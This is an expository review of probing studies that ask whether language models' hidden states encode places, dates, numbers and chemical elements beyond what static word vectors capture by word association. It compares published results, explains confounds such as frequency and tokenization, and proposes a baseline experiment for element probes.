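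The waves appeared in Wikipedia-trained word vectors for calendar years, and the hidden states of large language models had similar shapes. The words on the scale don't have to occur together for these shapes to appear. When Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence of two months from their data, the months' vectors still formed a circle, because words such as "ski" occur more often with December than with August.

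They did not study elements, and it isn't obvious that the assumption holds for elements. Iron, cobalt and nickel, which have consecutive atomic numbers, often appear together in text, but so do copper, silver and gold, which share a column of the periodic table.

### The same test on places and dates

In the closest published study, Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether language models learn "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or a more coherent representation of the world, and concluded that their probes supported the second. They ran 39,585 place names and 37,539 names of historical figures through Llama-2 models and trained linear probes on the hidden state at each name's last token. For Llama-2-7B, R² was 0.88 for coordinates and 0.79 for year of death. A small neural network with 256 units did hardly better than the linear probe on places and slightly worse on years, which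 they took as strong evidence that the encoding is linear.

Their probes got much worse at locating places in a country that was missing from the training data, but leaving out a century only raised the average error score for its people from 0.129 to 0.133. When they plotted the places in a left-out country, the predictions usually lay in the right direction from other places but not at the right coordinates. The researchers suggest that the model has its own map and that the probe memorises how to convert it into latitude and longitude.

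Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran the same probes on static vectors, which the earlier study had not done. He used that study's data, its division into training and test items, and ridge regression. He took three widely used sets of static vectors, GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText, and represented each name by the average of its words' vectors, without running the names through a network. R² was 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death.

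Averaging word vectors gives Birmingham in England and Birmingham in Alabama the same vector. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which computes a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article from the words around links to it and the articles it shares links with. The table compares these entity vectors with averaged word vectors and two language models on the same test items.

| | R², latitude | R², longitude | Median error, km | R², year of death | Median error, years |
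|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 | 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

For year of death, the entity vectors do about as well as Llama-2-7B, and Barenholtz could not distinguish the two R² values statistically. For coordinates, the entity vectors' median error is twice that of Pythia-2.8B, a smaller open model, so his description of them as matching it holds only for R². R² depends heavily on the largest errors, so two sets of predictions can have the same R² even if one is much more accurate for a typical place.

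To find out which words a probe could be using, Barenholtz looked for words whose GloVe vectors are more similar to a place name's vector the further east, west, north or south the place is. Names of eastern places were more similar to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", western ones to the names of American universities, and southern ones to "dengue". None of these words gives a coordinate, but their similarity to a place name correlated with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45.

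### Countries, centuries and the order within them

Most of the language models' advantage comes from placing items in the right country or century. Barenholtz scored a predictor that assigns each place the average position of its true country. Its R² is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than any of the probes. For historical figures, using the true century gives an R² that rounds to 1.00. He also replaced each prediction from Llama's probe with the probe's average prediction for the place's true country. This removes all of the probe's information about positions within countries, yet R² for latitude rose from 0.88 to 0.93.

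Within countries, Llama's predictions correlated at 0.35 with true latitude, compared with 0.06 for GloVe's. No representation ordered people within the same century much better than chance. Barenholtz argues that a real map or timeline should support this finer ordering, while word associations mainly sort items into groups, because people and places in the same group are described with much of the same vocabulary.

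One of his tests suggests that the hidden states contain more detail than 0.35 implies. He removed everything that a linear formula could predict from the country label and trained a new probe on what remained. Its R² for latitude was about zero, as expected, but its correlation within countries was 0.55. The original probe was trained to minimise the total error, nearly all of which comes from differences between countries, so getting the order within them right would have reduced that error very little. Similarly, period alone accounts for 92 per cent of the variance in atomic number, so a probe trained on all fifty elements may be a poor measure of how well the model orders the elements within a period.

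Barenholtz then left out whole continents and, in a separate test, each of five long periods of history. The table gives R² over all the left-out items.

| | GloVe | Entity vectors | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latitude, continent left out | −0.52 | −0.03 | −0.31 | −0.22 |
| Longitude, continent left out | −0.89 | −0.68 | −0.74 | −0.64 |
| Year of death, period left out | −0.11 | −0.27 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

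On continents, every representation did worse than guessing the average position. On periods, the two language models kept some accuracy, while all the static vectors failed.

Leaving out a continent is a hard test, though. Without the Americas, the training data contain hardly any places that far west except some Pacific islands, so the probe mostly has to extrapolate. Llama's median longitude error for the Americas was 152 degrees. Prediction is easier for a period with training data before and after it. When the probe was trained without people who died between 1600 and 1814, its median error for them was 97 years with Llama and 183 with GloVe. This may also explain why Gurnee and Tegmark saw so little effect from leaving out one century at a time. For elements, it is another reason to leave out period 3 or 4 instead of period 5.

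Barenholtz acknowledges that the entity vectors have an unfair advantage, because each one already belongs to the right place or person, while a language model has to identify the place or person from the name. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of the datasets, and cover only 89 per cent of the places and 63 per cent of the people, and those covered are easier for every method. But averaging ignores word order, so it probably understates what word associations can provide. He tested no model larger than Llama-2-7B and made no interventions. He claims only that accurate probes can't establish that language models have an internal map, not that they lack one.

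He ran similar comparisons for pain and emotions, but not for elements. Static vectors could do better on elements than on places, because elements form a small, closed set that textbooks describe systematically, and the periodic table is a frequent topic of the texts. They could also do worse, because the probe has only fifty examples instead of tens of thousands.

### What static vectors show about elements

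The best-known evidence comes from *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature* (2019). Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues trained word2vec on 1.5 million abstracts about inorganic materials, which gave each word a vector of 200 numbers. They plotted the vectors for the names of 100 elements in two dimensions using t-SNE, the same method Lei and Cooper used. Chemically similar elements formed clusters, which ran from the alkali metals in one corner to the noble gases in the opposite corner. Atomic number generally increased along the other diagonal.

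Tshitoyan and colleagues replaced the numbers in the abstracts with a single placeholder before training. The trend in the vectors must therefore come from the other words around each element, not from atomic numbers written in digits.

Lei and Cooper's plots of Llama show much the same two patterns, so they are not evidence that Llama's layers encode anything beyond word association. But t-SNE plots are only weak evidence about static vectors too.

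Tshitoyan and colleagues also gave the element vectors to a small neural network, which predicted the formation energies of about 10,000 crystalline compounds with an average error of 0.056 electronvolts per atom. An earlier study with hand-picked chemical features had reported an error of about 0.1. But the new compounds in the test set contained only elements that also appeared in the training set. Because the thousands of training compounds contained at most a hundred elements, the network could have learned from them how each element behaves and used the vectors only to tell the elements apart.

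Static vectors trained on Wikipedia group the elements less neatly. In *Graph Learning Metallic Glass Discovery from Wikipedia*, Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) represented 47 elements with Wikipedia2Vec, the tool behind Barenholtz's entity vectors. Gold was close to silver and zirconium was close to hafnium, which in both cases is an element from the same column of the periodic table. The rare earth metals formed a cluster. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the vectors capture "fundamental chemical periodicity", but most of the other elements are scattered in their two-dimensional plots. The choice of text probably matters, since Tshitoyan and colleagues found that vectors trained on all of Wikipedia did substantially worse on materials science analogies than vectors trained on the abstracts they had collected.

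In *Element2Vec*, Li, Lai and colleagues (2025) gave the text of each element's Wikipedia page to an embedding model based on Google's Gemini. The model turns a whole passage into one vector, so despite the paper's name, these aren't static word vectors. The vectors clustered by chemical family, most clearly when Li and colleagues split each page into topics such as thermal and chemical properties, added a summary to each part and combined the results. A Wikipedia page on an element typically gives its atomic number, group and period, so these vectors can't serve as a baseline for word association. They show that a language model can preserve facts from a text it has just processed.

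For some practical purposes, static vectors do as well as those from larger models. *From Word2Vec to Transformers* (Zhang and Stricker, 2026) used text-based vectors to choose which metal alloys and oxides to test as catalysts. It represented each material by a weighted average of its elements' vectors, measured its similarity to the terms "conductivity" and "dielectric", and kept the materials with the most extreme combinations of the two similarities. In one set of 327 alloys, the word2vec shortlist had 9 candidates, the best of which was within 3.8 per cent of the best in the whole set. The shortlists from two transformer models included the best alloy, but had 93 and 154 candidates.

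Word2vec kept the fewest candidates in 8 of the 14 sets that Zhang and Stricker list for these three methods, but in a set of silver, palladium and platinum alloys it lost 23 per cent of the best performance. The comparison concerns screening, where vectors only have to rank mixtures on two broad concepts. They can do this well without containing anything like atomic number.

### Common elements are often light

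Word frequency is a separate explanation. The eight most abundant elements in the Earth's crust are all among the first 26, and many of the elements people write about most, such as oxygen, carbon and sodium, are light. If a hidden state reflects how common an element's name is, a probe could use that as a rough guide to atomic number. For example, if the correlation between atomic number and log frequency were −0.6 across the fifty elements, a linear probe that used only log frequency would have an R² of 0.36.

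Static vectors are a poor control for word frequency, because the formula behind them divides by how often each word occurs. If "silver" became twice as common and occurred twice as often with every other word, its row of values would stay the same. Frequency doesn't cancel completely, because rare words provide fewer examples to learn from. But static vectors could still score low on atomic number even if a probe on Llama's hidden states relied heavily on frequency.

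Frequency can also affect how well a model learns about an item. Gurnee and Tegmark got an R² of only 0.22 when they probed Llama-2-7B for places in New York City, which they attribute to the obscurity of many of the names. A probe for elements might therefore make larger errors on scandium or niobium than on iron, however the model encodes what it has learned.

Elements that break the trend can help show whether a probe relies on word frequency. Silver and tin are familiar words with atomic numbers of 47 and 50, while beryllium and scandium are much less familiar but have atomic numbers of only 4 and 21. A probe that relied on frequency would place silver and tin too low and beryllium and scandium too high. Researchers could also count the names in a large body of text and fit the same regression to the counts alone. Cacioli's frequency control can't substitute for this, because it used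 numbers and ordinary nouns, not element names.

### Association as a way of storing chemistry

One could reply that word association may be how a model stores its knowledge of chemistry. People write about chlorine and bromine in similar words because the two elements react in similar ways. *A non-orthogonal representation of the chemical space* (2024) finds comparable clusters without using any text, by recording which elements can replace one another in crystals. Its map differs significantly from one based on text-mined vectors, but both sources reflect real chemistry, so a model that learned the clusters from text has learned something true about the elements.

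A model can also compute with structure that comes from word associations. Karkada and colleagues derive the circular arrangement of months from word statistics, and Feucht and colleagues found that moving Llama's hidden states along circular features changes which month it outputs. Finding a pattern in static vectors may therefore explain where the model's representation comes from, but it doesn't rule out that the model uses that representation.

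Unlike static vectors, hidden states also change with the sentence. "May" is both a month and a verb, so Karkada and colleagues had to leave it out when they plotted the circle of months from altered word statistics. In a language model, when a prompt made the meaning clear, the months formed a better circle from layer to layer. Element names and symbols can be ambiguous too. "Tin" is also a container, and "He", "Be", "As" and "In", all symbols of elements among the first fifty, are also common English words.

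The language models were also more precise. Llama-2-7B's median error for places was less than a third of the entity vectors' error. Llama can also output an element's exact atomic number, while a probe with an R² of 0.9 would typically be off by four or five. But exact answers aren't evidence that the model encodes atomic numbers on a scale, because it could have memorised the number for each element.

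Interventions are the strongest part of the reply, since a static vector produces no answer that an edit could change. When Heinzerling and Inui pushed a hidden state along one direction, Llama 2 13B gave steadily later birth years, which a static-vector baseline can't explain. The intervention evidence on elements is weaker, because Lei and Cooper's edits could have succeeded by placing an element close to its neighbours or its chemical family, and word association alone might produce both kinds of closeness.

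### Running the element probes on static vectors

The experiment that would settle much of this is cheap. It would repeat Lei and Cooper's probes for atomic number, group, period and the other attributes with static vectors in place of hidden states:

1. Collect static vectors for the fifty elements from several sources, including one trained on general text, the materials science vectors of Tshitoyan and colleagues, and Wikipedia2Vec's entity vectors. Use full names, because the GloVe vectors that Barenholtz used are in lower case and would represent helium's symbol by the pronoun "he".
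2. Average Llama's hidden states over the 11 phrasings at each layer, so that every element has one vector in both conditions. This also prevents phrasings of the same element from appearing in both the training and the test data.
3. Reduce both kinds of vector to the same number of dimensions, perhaps 20, using only the training elements. Otherwise Llama would have 8,192 numbers per element and word2vec only 200.
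4. Train the same probes on both, with the same elements, periods and groups left out, and add a probe that receives only word frequency.
5. Compare the errors element by element, and report the order within periods and families separately from the overall R².

Llama's starting vector for each token is also fixed. One of Lei and Cooper's templates puts the element first, as in "Mg's atomic number is", so the hidden state at "Mg" is the same whichever attribute follows. Comparing probes on that token's starting vector with probes on its hidden states in later layers would show how much the layers add, provided the probes are tested on unseen elements.

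The family averages calculated earlier suggest testing static vectors on both group and atomic number. If static vectors predicted group well but failed on atomic number, word association could account for the chemical families but not for the numerical order. If they matched Llama on both, the attributes would still be linearly decodable, but the probe results would no longer be evidence for anything beyond association. A clear advantage for Llama on the order of elements within a family or period would be much harder to explain by association, especially if it remained after controlling for frequency.

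Hydrogen would be a useful test case. It is in group 1 with the alkali metals, but texts describe it as a gas and a non-metal, and the other non-metals in its family have an average group of about 15. A probe that relied on the words that appear near "hydrogen" should place it far to the right in the periodic table.

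## Differences between model sizes and families

Word2vec and Llama differ in training text, design and size, so even a clear gap between their probe scores wouldn't show which difference mattered. Comparisons between two language models have the same problem to a lesser degree. Their scores are also comparable only within one study, because scores depend on the data. An R² of 0.99 would be impressive for predicting the atomic number of unseen elements, but digit count alone achieves it on Zhu and colleagues' addition problems.

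### Two sizes of LLaMA-2 and one Mistral

Zhu and colleagues gave the same addition problems to LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B. LLaMA-2-13B did no better than LLaMA-2-7B on any probing score, while Mistral did better than both on all of them. In the test on eight-digit numbers, Mistral's share of predictions within 1 per cent also fell less steeply as the numbers got longer.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the ability to encode numbers is similar across model sizes, differs between families and correlates with mathematical ability. Three models are little evidence for these claims, because the claim about size depends on one pair of models and the other two depend on Mistral alone.

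The tokenizer probably doesn't explain Mistral's lead, because all three models split numbers into single digits. The penalty on the probes might explain part of it. Zhu and colleagues used λ = 0.1 for every model, which restricts a probe more when the model's hidden states are smaller.

The researchers edited hidden states only in Mistral-7B, so the study can't show whether the models differ in how they use the encoded values. The baselines included a null intervention and a random direction, but in the text the researchers compare the 73 per cent success rate only with the null intervention.

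### The same frequencies in three families

In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared the starting vectors for the numbers 0 to 999 in eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. Each of these numbers is a single token in all eight models.

Coordinates in one model don't correspond to those in another, so the researchers couldn't compare the vectors directly. Instead, they used representational similarity analysis, which measures how similar each pair of numbers is within each model, then compares those similarities between models. Two models whose vectors differed only by a rotation would get a perfect score. For every pair of models, the score was higher for numbers than for a random sample of 1,000 other tokens, although some models, especially in the Phi family, matched the others less well.

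As a second measure, they applied a Fourier transform to each model's number vectors and ranked the frequencies by strength. The 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all eight models. They chose 63 because it was the longest list with perfect agreement, but the agreement is still far above chance, since two random selections of 63 from the 500 possible frequencies would share about eight.

Two models can share frequencies, though, without arranging numbers in the same way. Any feature that depends only on a number's last two digits repeats every 100 numbers, so it can contain only 50 of the 500 frequencies. Two models that both encoded the last two digits would therefore share much of the list, even if one used circles and the other used yes-or-no labels.

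*Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models* (2025), apparently an earlier version of the paper, called the models' representations "interchangeable", but the researchers never moved a vector or a probe from one model to another. They tested transfer only between layers of the same model. When they trained a probe on all layers but one and tested it on the remaining layer, it was close to 100 per cent accurate for most intermediate layers.

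Their probe gives each candidate number $r$ a score:

$$s(r) = \sum_j a_j \sin(f_j r + \phi_j)\, z_j, \qquad z = Wh$$

The probe learns $W$ and the amplitude $a_j$, frequency $f_j$ and phase $\phi_j$ of each wave during training, and it predicts the number with the highest score. Every score is still a weighted sum of the hidden state $h$, so the probe is a linear classifier. The waves link the weights for different numbers, so the probe can predict numbers that were missing from its training data.

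In six models from the three families, such probes read numbers in recipes, medical codes, dates and word problems, mostly with over 90 per cent accuracy. Accuracy was lowest in the first and last layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on ordinary text also worked on arithmetic prompts, but those trained on arithmetic prompts did badly on ordinary text. A difference between models on addition problems, such as Mistral's lead over LLaMA-2, may therefore not hold for other kinds of text.

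Štefánik and colleagues also tested whether three models use the encoded numbers in arithmetic. When a model got a multiplication or division wrong, they moved its hidden state towards a vector that the probe decoded as the right answer. This corrected up to 30 per cent of the multiplication errors and 42 per cent of the division errors. These figures are best cases, because they chose the edit strength that worked best at each layer.

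### A shared period without a readable digit

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger reason not to infer that models share a code because they share frequencies. It reports peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number vectors of transformers, the type of network described so far. The same peaks appear in static word vectors and in recurrent networks, which process a text one token at a time and carry a summary forward. Even a list of how often each number occurs in the training text has these peaks, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

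A peak at period 10 means only that the average vectors for the ten last digits differ. It doesn't guarantee that a linear classifier can tell the digits apart. Fu and colleagues prove this with vectors that have a single coordinate:

$$e(n) = A \times (\text{last digit of } n) + B \times (\text{the remaining digits of } n)$$

The table shows two versions for the numbers 0 to 999, both with $A = 5$.

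| Number | $B = 0.03$ | $B = 31$ |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 35 | 35 |
| 8 | 40 | 40 |
| 17 | 35.03 | 66 |
| 997 | 37.97 | 3,104 |

When $B$ is small, all the numbers ending in 7 lie between 35 and 38 and all those ending in 8 lie between 40 and 43, so a linear classifier can identify the last digit. When $B$ is large, the numbers lie only roughly in order of size (10 comes before 9, for example), and those ending in 7 are scattered along the whole line. No linear classifier can then get more than 10.9 per cent right, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Yet the Fourier peak at period 10 is equally strong in both cases. A regression probe for the size of the number would work well when $B$ is large and hardly at all when it is small.

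To measure separability, Fu and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict the remainder when a number is divided by $T$. They scored them with Cohen's κ, which corrects for guessing:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}$$

A κ of 0 means chance performance, and a κ of 1, or 100 per cent, means perfect performance. The researchers then trained several kinds of model on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. The networks had between 232 and 320 million parameters. The table gives κ for the last digit, where $T$ is 10. Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet are recent recurrent designs, the LSTM is an older one, and PPMI makes word vectors directly from co-occurrence counts. Muon and AdamW are optimisers, which adjust a network's weights during training.

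| Model | κ for the last digit, per cent |
|---|---|
| Transformer, Muon | 85.4 |
| Mamba-2, AdamW | 80.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet, Muon | 77.8 |
| Mamba-2, Muon | 76.7 |
| Transformer, AdamW | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet, AdamW | 69.7 |
| LSTM with residual connections | 39 |
| Word2vec | 29.3 |
| PPMI | 27.1 |
| LSTM | near 0 |

The ordinary LSTM had even stronger peaks than the transformer, but the last digits could not be read from it. Adding residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it, made those digits partly readable.

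Changing only the optimiser moved the transformer's score by 13 points, more than the gap between the transformer and either recent recurrent design when all three were trained with the Muon optimiser. A difference between two published models could therefore come from a training choice rather than from size or family.

The training text matters too. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in it with a random one, drawn in proportion to how often each number occurs, the peaks remained but κ fell to chance. When they replaced the numbers in each passage with a sequence of numbers from other documents, κ for the transformer fell to 28.8. The words around a number evidently help a model learn its last digit, much as the words around an element help it learn the element's family.

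### Larger models and harder remainders

Fu and colleagues also tested eight published models, which gives a better comparison of sizes than Zhu and colleagues' single pair. The table shows κ as a percentage for seven of the eight.

| Model | Parameters | $T = 10$ | $T = 3$ | $T = 7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 99.9 | −3.5 | −9.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.3 billion | 99.8 | 34.3 | −7.1 |
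| Mamba-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 99.9 | 99.4 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 billion | 99.9 | 73.7 | −10.1 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 7 billion | 100.0 | 48.5 | −8.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 100.0 | 99.8 | −10.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 99.9 | 98.8 | 84.4 |

A classifier can read a number's last digit from even the smallest model, so size makes no difference for that property. The remainder after division by 3 is harder to read because it depends on how all the digits combine. A linear classifier can't recover it perfectly from vectors that only store each digit separately, so the near-perfect score for Llama-3-8B suggests that its number vectors contain something besides separate digits.

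Among the Llama 3 models, the score for $T = 3$ rises steadily with size. But Mamba-2.8B scores twice as high as Falcon-Mamba-7B, so size can't be the only cause. Larger models also tend to have longer vectors, which give the classifier more weights to fit.

### What a tokenizer can change

Most published models differ in tokenizer, training text and design all at once. Fu and colleagues isolated the tokenizer's effect by training transformers from scratch on six-digit addition, once with numbers split into three-digit tokens and once with most numbers as single tokens. Only the model with three-digit tokens developed the peaks and readable remainders for 2, 5 and 10.

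An example shows why splitting could matter. In three-digit tokens, 123456 + 654789 is

$$[123, 456] + [654, 789] = [778, 245]$$

The last two tokens add up to 1,245, so the model has to output 245 and carry 1. Each output token is the remainder after dividing a sum by 1,000, which favours learning features that repeat at regular intervals. When the whole sum fits in one token, the model doesn't need to calculate a remainder. In a similar experiment with three-digit sums, the representation varied with the optimiser and the random starting weights.

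These models were trained only on addition, so the result doesn't directly apply to a model trained on ordinary text. But it shows that the tokenizer alone can change how a network represents numbers.

### Three Llama models on the elements

For elements, the models differ most in classification by group. Llama 2 7B scored below 0.4 and Llama 3.1 8B above 0.8, although their regression results were similar. Lei and Cooper suggest the tokenizer may be the cause, since only Llama 2 splits 12 into two tokens.

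We can estimate how much the splitting could reduce accuracy. The group number begins with 1 for 32 of the 50 elements: the five in group 1 and the 27 in groups 10 to 18. A classifier given only the first digit would get the other 18 elements right. Its best guess for the 32 would be group 1, which is correct for five of them, so its accuracy would be 23 out of 50, or 0.46. Llama 2's accuracy was a little lower, so the tokenizer explanation is plausible.

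But regression from the first digit alone could reach an R² of at most 0.43 for group. If Llama 2's R² was well above that, its hidden states must contain more than the first digit. The shared first token might still make the hidden states for groups 10 to 18 more similar to those for group 1, without making them identical, which would hurt a classifier more than a regression.

The two models also belong to different generations, and Meta trained the newer one on far more text. Their similar size rules out size as the main cause, but the effects of generation and tokenizer can't be separated because both changed. Only the comparison between Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B varies size while keeping generation and tokenizer constant. Barenholtz's comparison of Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B on places can't separate the effects of size and family, since those models differ in both.

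Two checks could show whether the gap for group comes from the tokenizer or the model generation. If the tokenizer is responsible, there should be no similar gap for period, because every period in the sample has a one-digit number. Llama 2's probe for group should also confuse zinc (group 12) with lithium (group 1) more often than with cobalt (group 9), even though cobalt's group number is much closer to zinc's.

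The gap in R² between continuation and question prompts widened in the late layers, but more slowly in the larger models. Lei and Cooper suggest that larger models keep facts more stable across types of prompt.

The comparison covers three models, two of them almost the same size, so it mainly contrasts the 70B model with the other two. If "more slowly" means per layer, the difference may partly reflect the 70B model's larger number of layers. The last 40 per cent of the layers is 32 layers in the 70B model and about 13 in the 8B model, so the same total increase would be less than half as steep in the 70B model. The 70B model's hidden states are also longer, so the probes differ as well as the models.

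### Probes on compounds

Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) compared model families in *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, though they studied compounds rather than single elements. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to predict a material's band gap and dielectric constant from its chemical formula. The band gap is the energy that determines whether a material conducts electricity, and the dielectric constant measures how strongly it polarises in an electric field. The team then trained probes on the hidden states of the fine-tuned models, so the results don't show what the original models encoded.

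For the band gap, probes on the intermediate layers matched or beat the text answers of all three models. For the dielectric constant, the probes were much worse than the text answers overall, but they came closer on compounds with typical values, where the models seem to differ. The table gives the probe's error as a multiple of the text error, and the baseline text error that Venugopal and colleagues list for each model.

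| Model | Probe error divided by text error | Text error | Implied probe error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.9 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.3 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.8 |

The last column multiplies the first two, assuming that the ratios use those baselines. On that assumption, the probes have nearly the same error in every model, and Llama-2's probe has the best ratio only because its text answers are the worst. In Yuchi and colleagues' seven models, the answers also differed far more in accuracy than the probes did. Models that encode similar information can evidently give answers of very different quality.

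Venugopal and colleagues also concluded that size matters little after fine-tuning once a model has about 7 billion parameters. They based this on text answers from 25 models, and the three models they probed each had only 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### Which models researchers have tested

The table lists the main comparisons of numbers, elements and compounds.

| Tested for | Models | Study |
|---|---|---|
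| Size of numbers in sums | LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B, Mistral-7B | Zhu and colleagues |
| Digits on circles | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B | Levy and Geva |
| Number helix | GPT-J, Llama-3.1-8B | Kantamneni and Tegmark |
| Logarithmic spacing | One model each from Llama, Mistral and Qwen | Cacioli |
| Comparison across notations | Seven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters | Yuchi and colleagues |
| Shared frequencies | Eight models from OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 | Štefánik and colleagues |
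| Readable remainders | Eight published models, plus small ones trained for the study | Fu and colleagues |
| Element attributes | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B | Lei and Cooper |
| Properties of compounds | Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, all fine-tuned | Venugopal and colleagues |

Lei and Cooper's results on elements come from a single model family, so they don't show whether Qwen, Gemma, Mistral or newer open models encode the elements the same way. Mistral-7B would be a good model to test next because it splits numbers into digits, as Llama 2 does. If probes on Mistral-7B also predicted an element's group well by regression but poorly by classification, that would support the tokenizer explanation.

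Outside researchers can't run these probes on models offered only through an online service, because the companies don't give users the hidden states. GPT-4.1 answered most of Yuchi and colleagues' comparisons correctly, but nobody outside OpenAI can check how it represented the numbers. The answers of such models are also hard to compare over time. Venugopal and colleagues put the same band-gap questions to several GPT models over 18 months, and the error varied by 9 to 43 per cent from its average. They attribute the largest change to OpenAI replacing the version of GPT-4o behind the service in November 2024.
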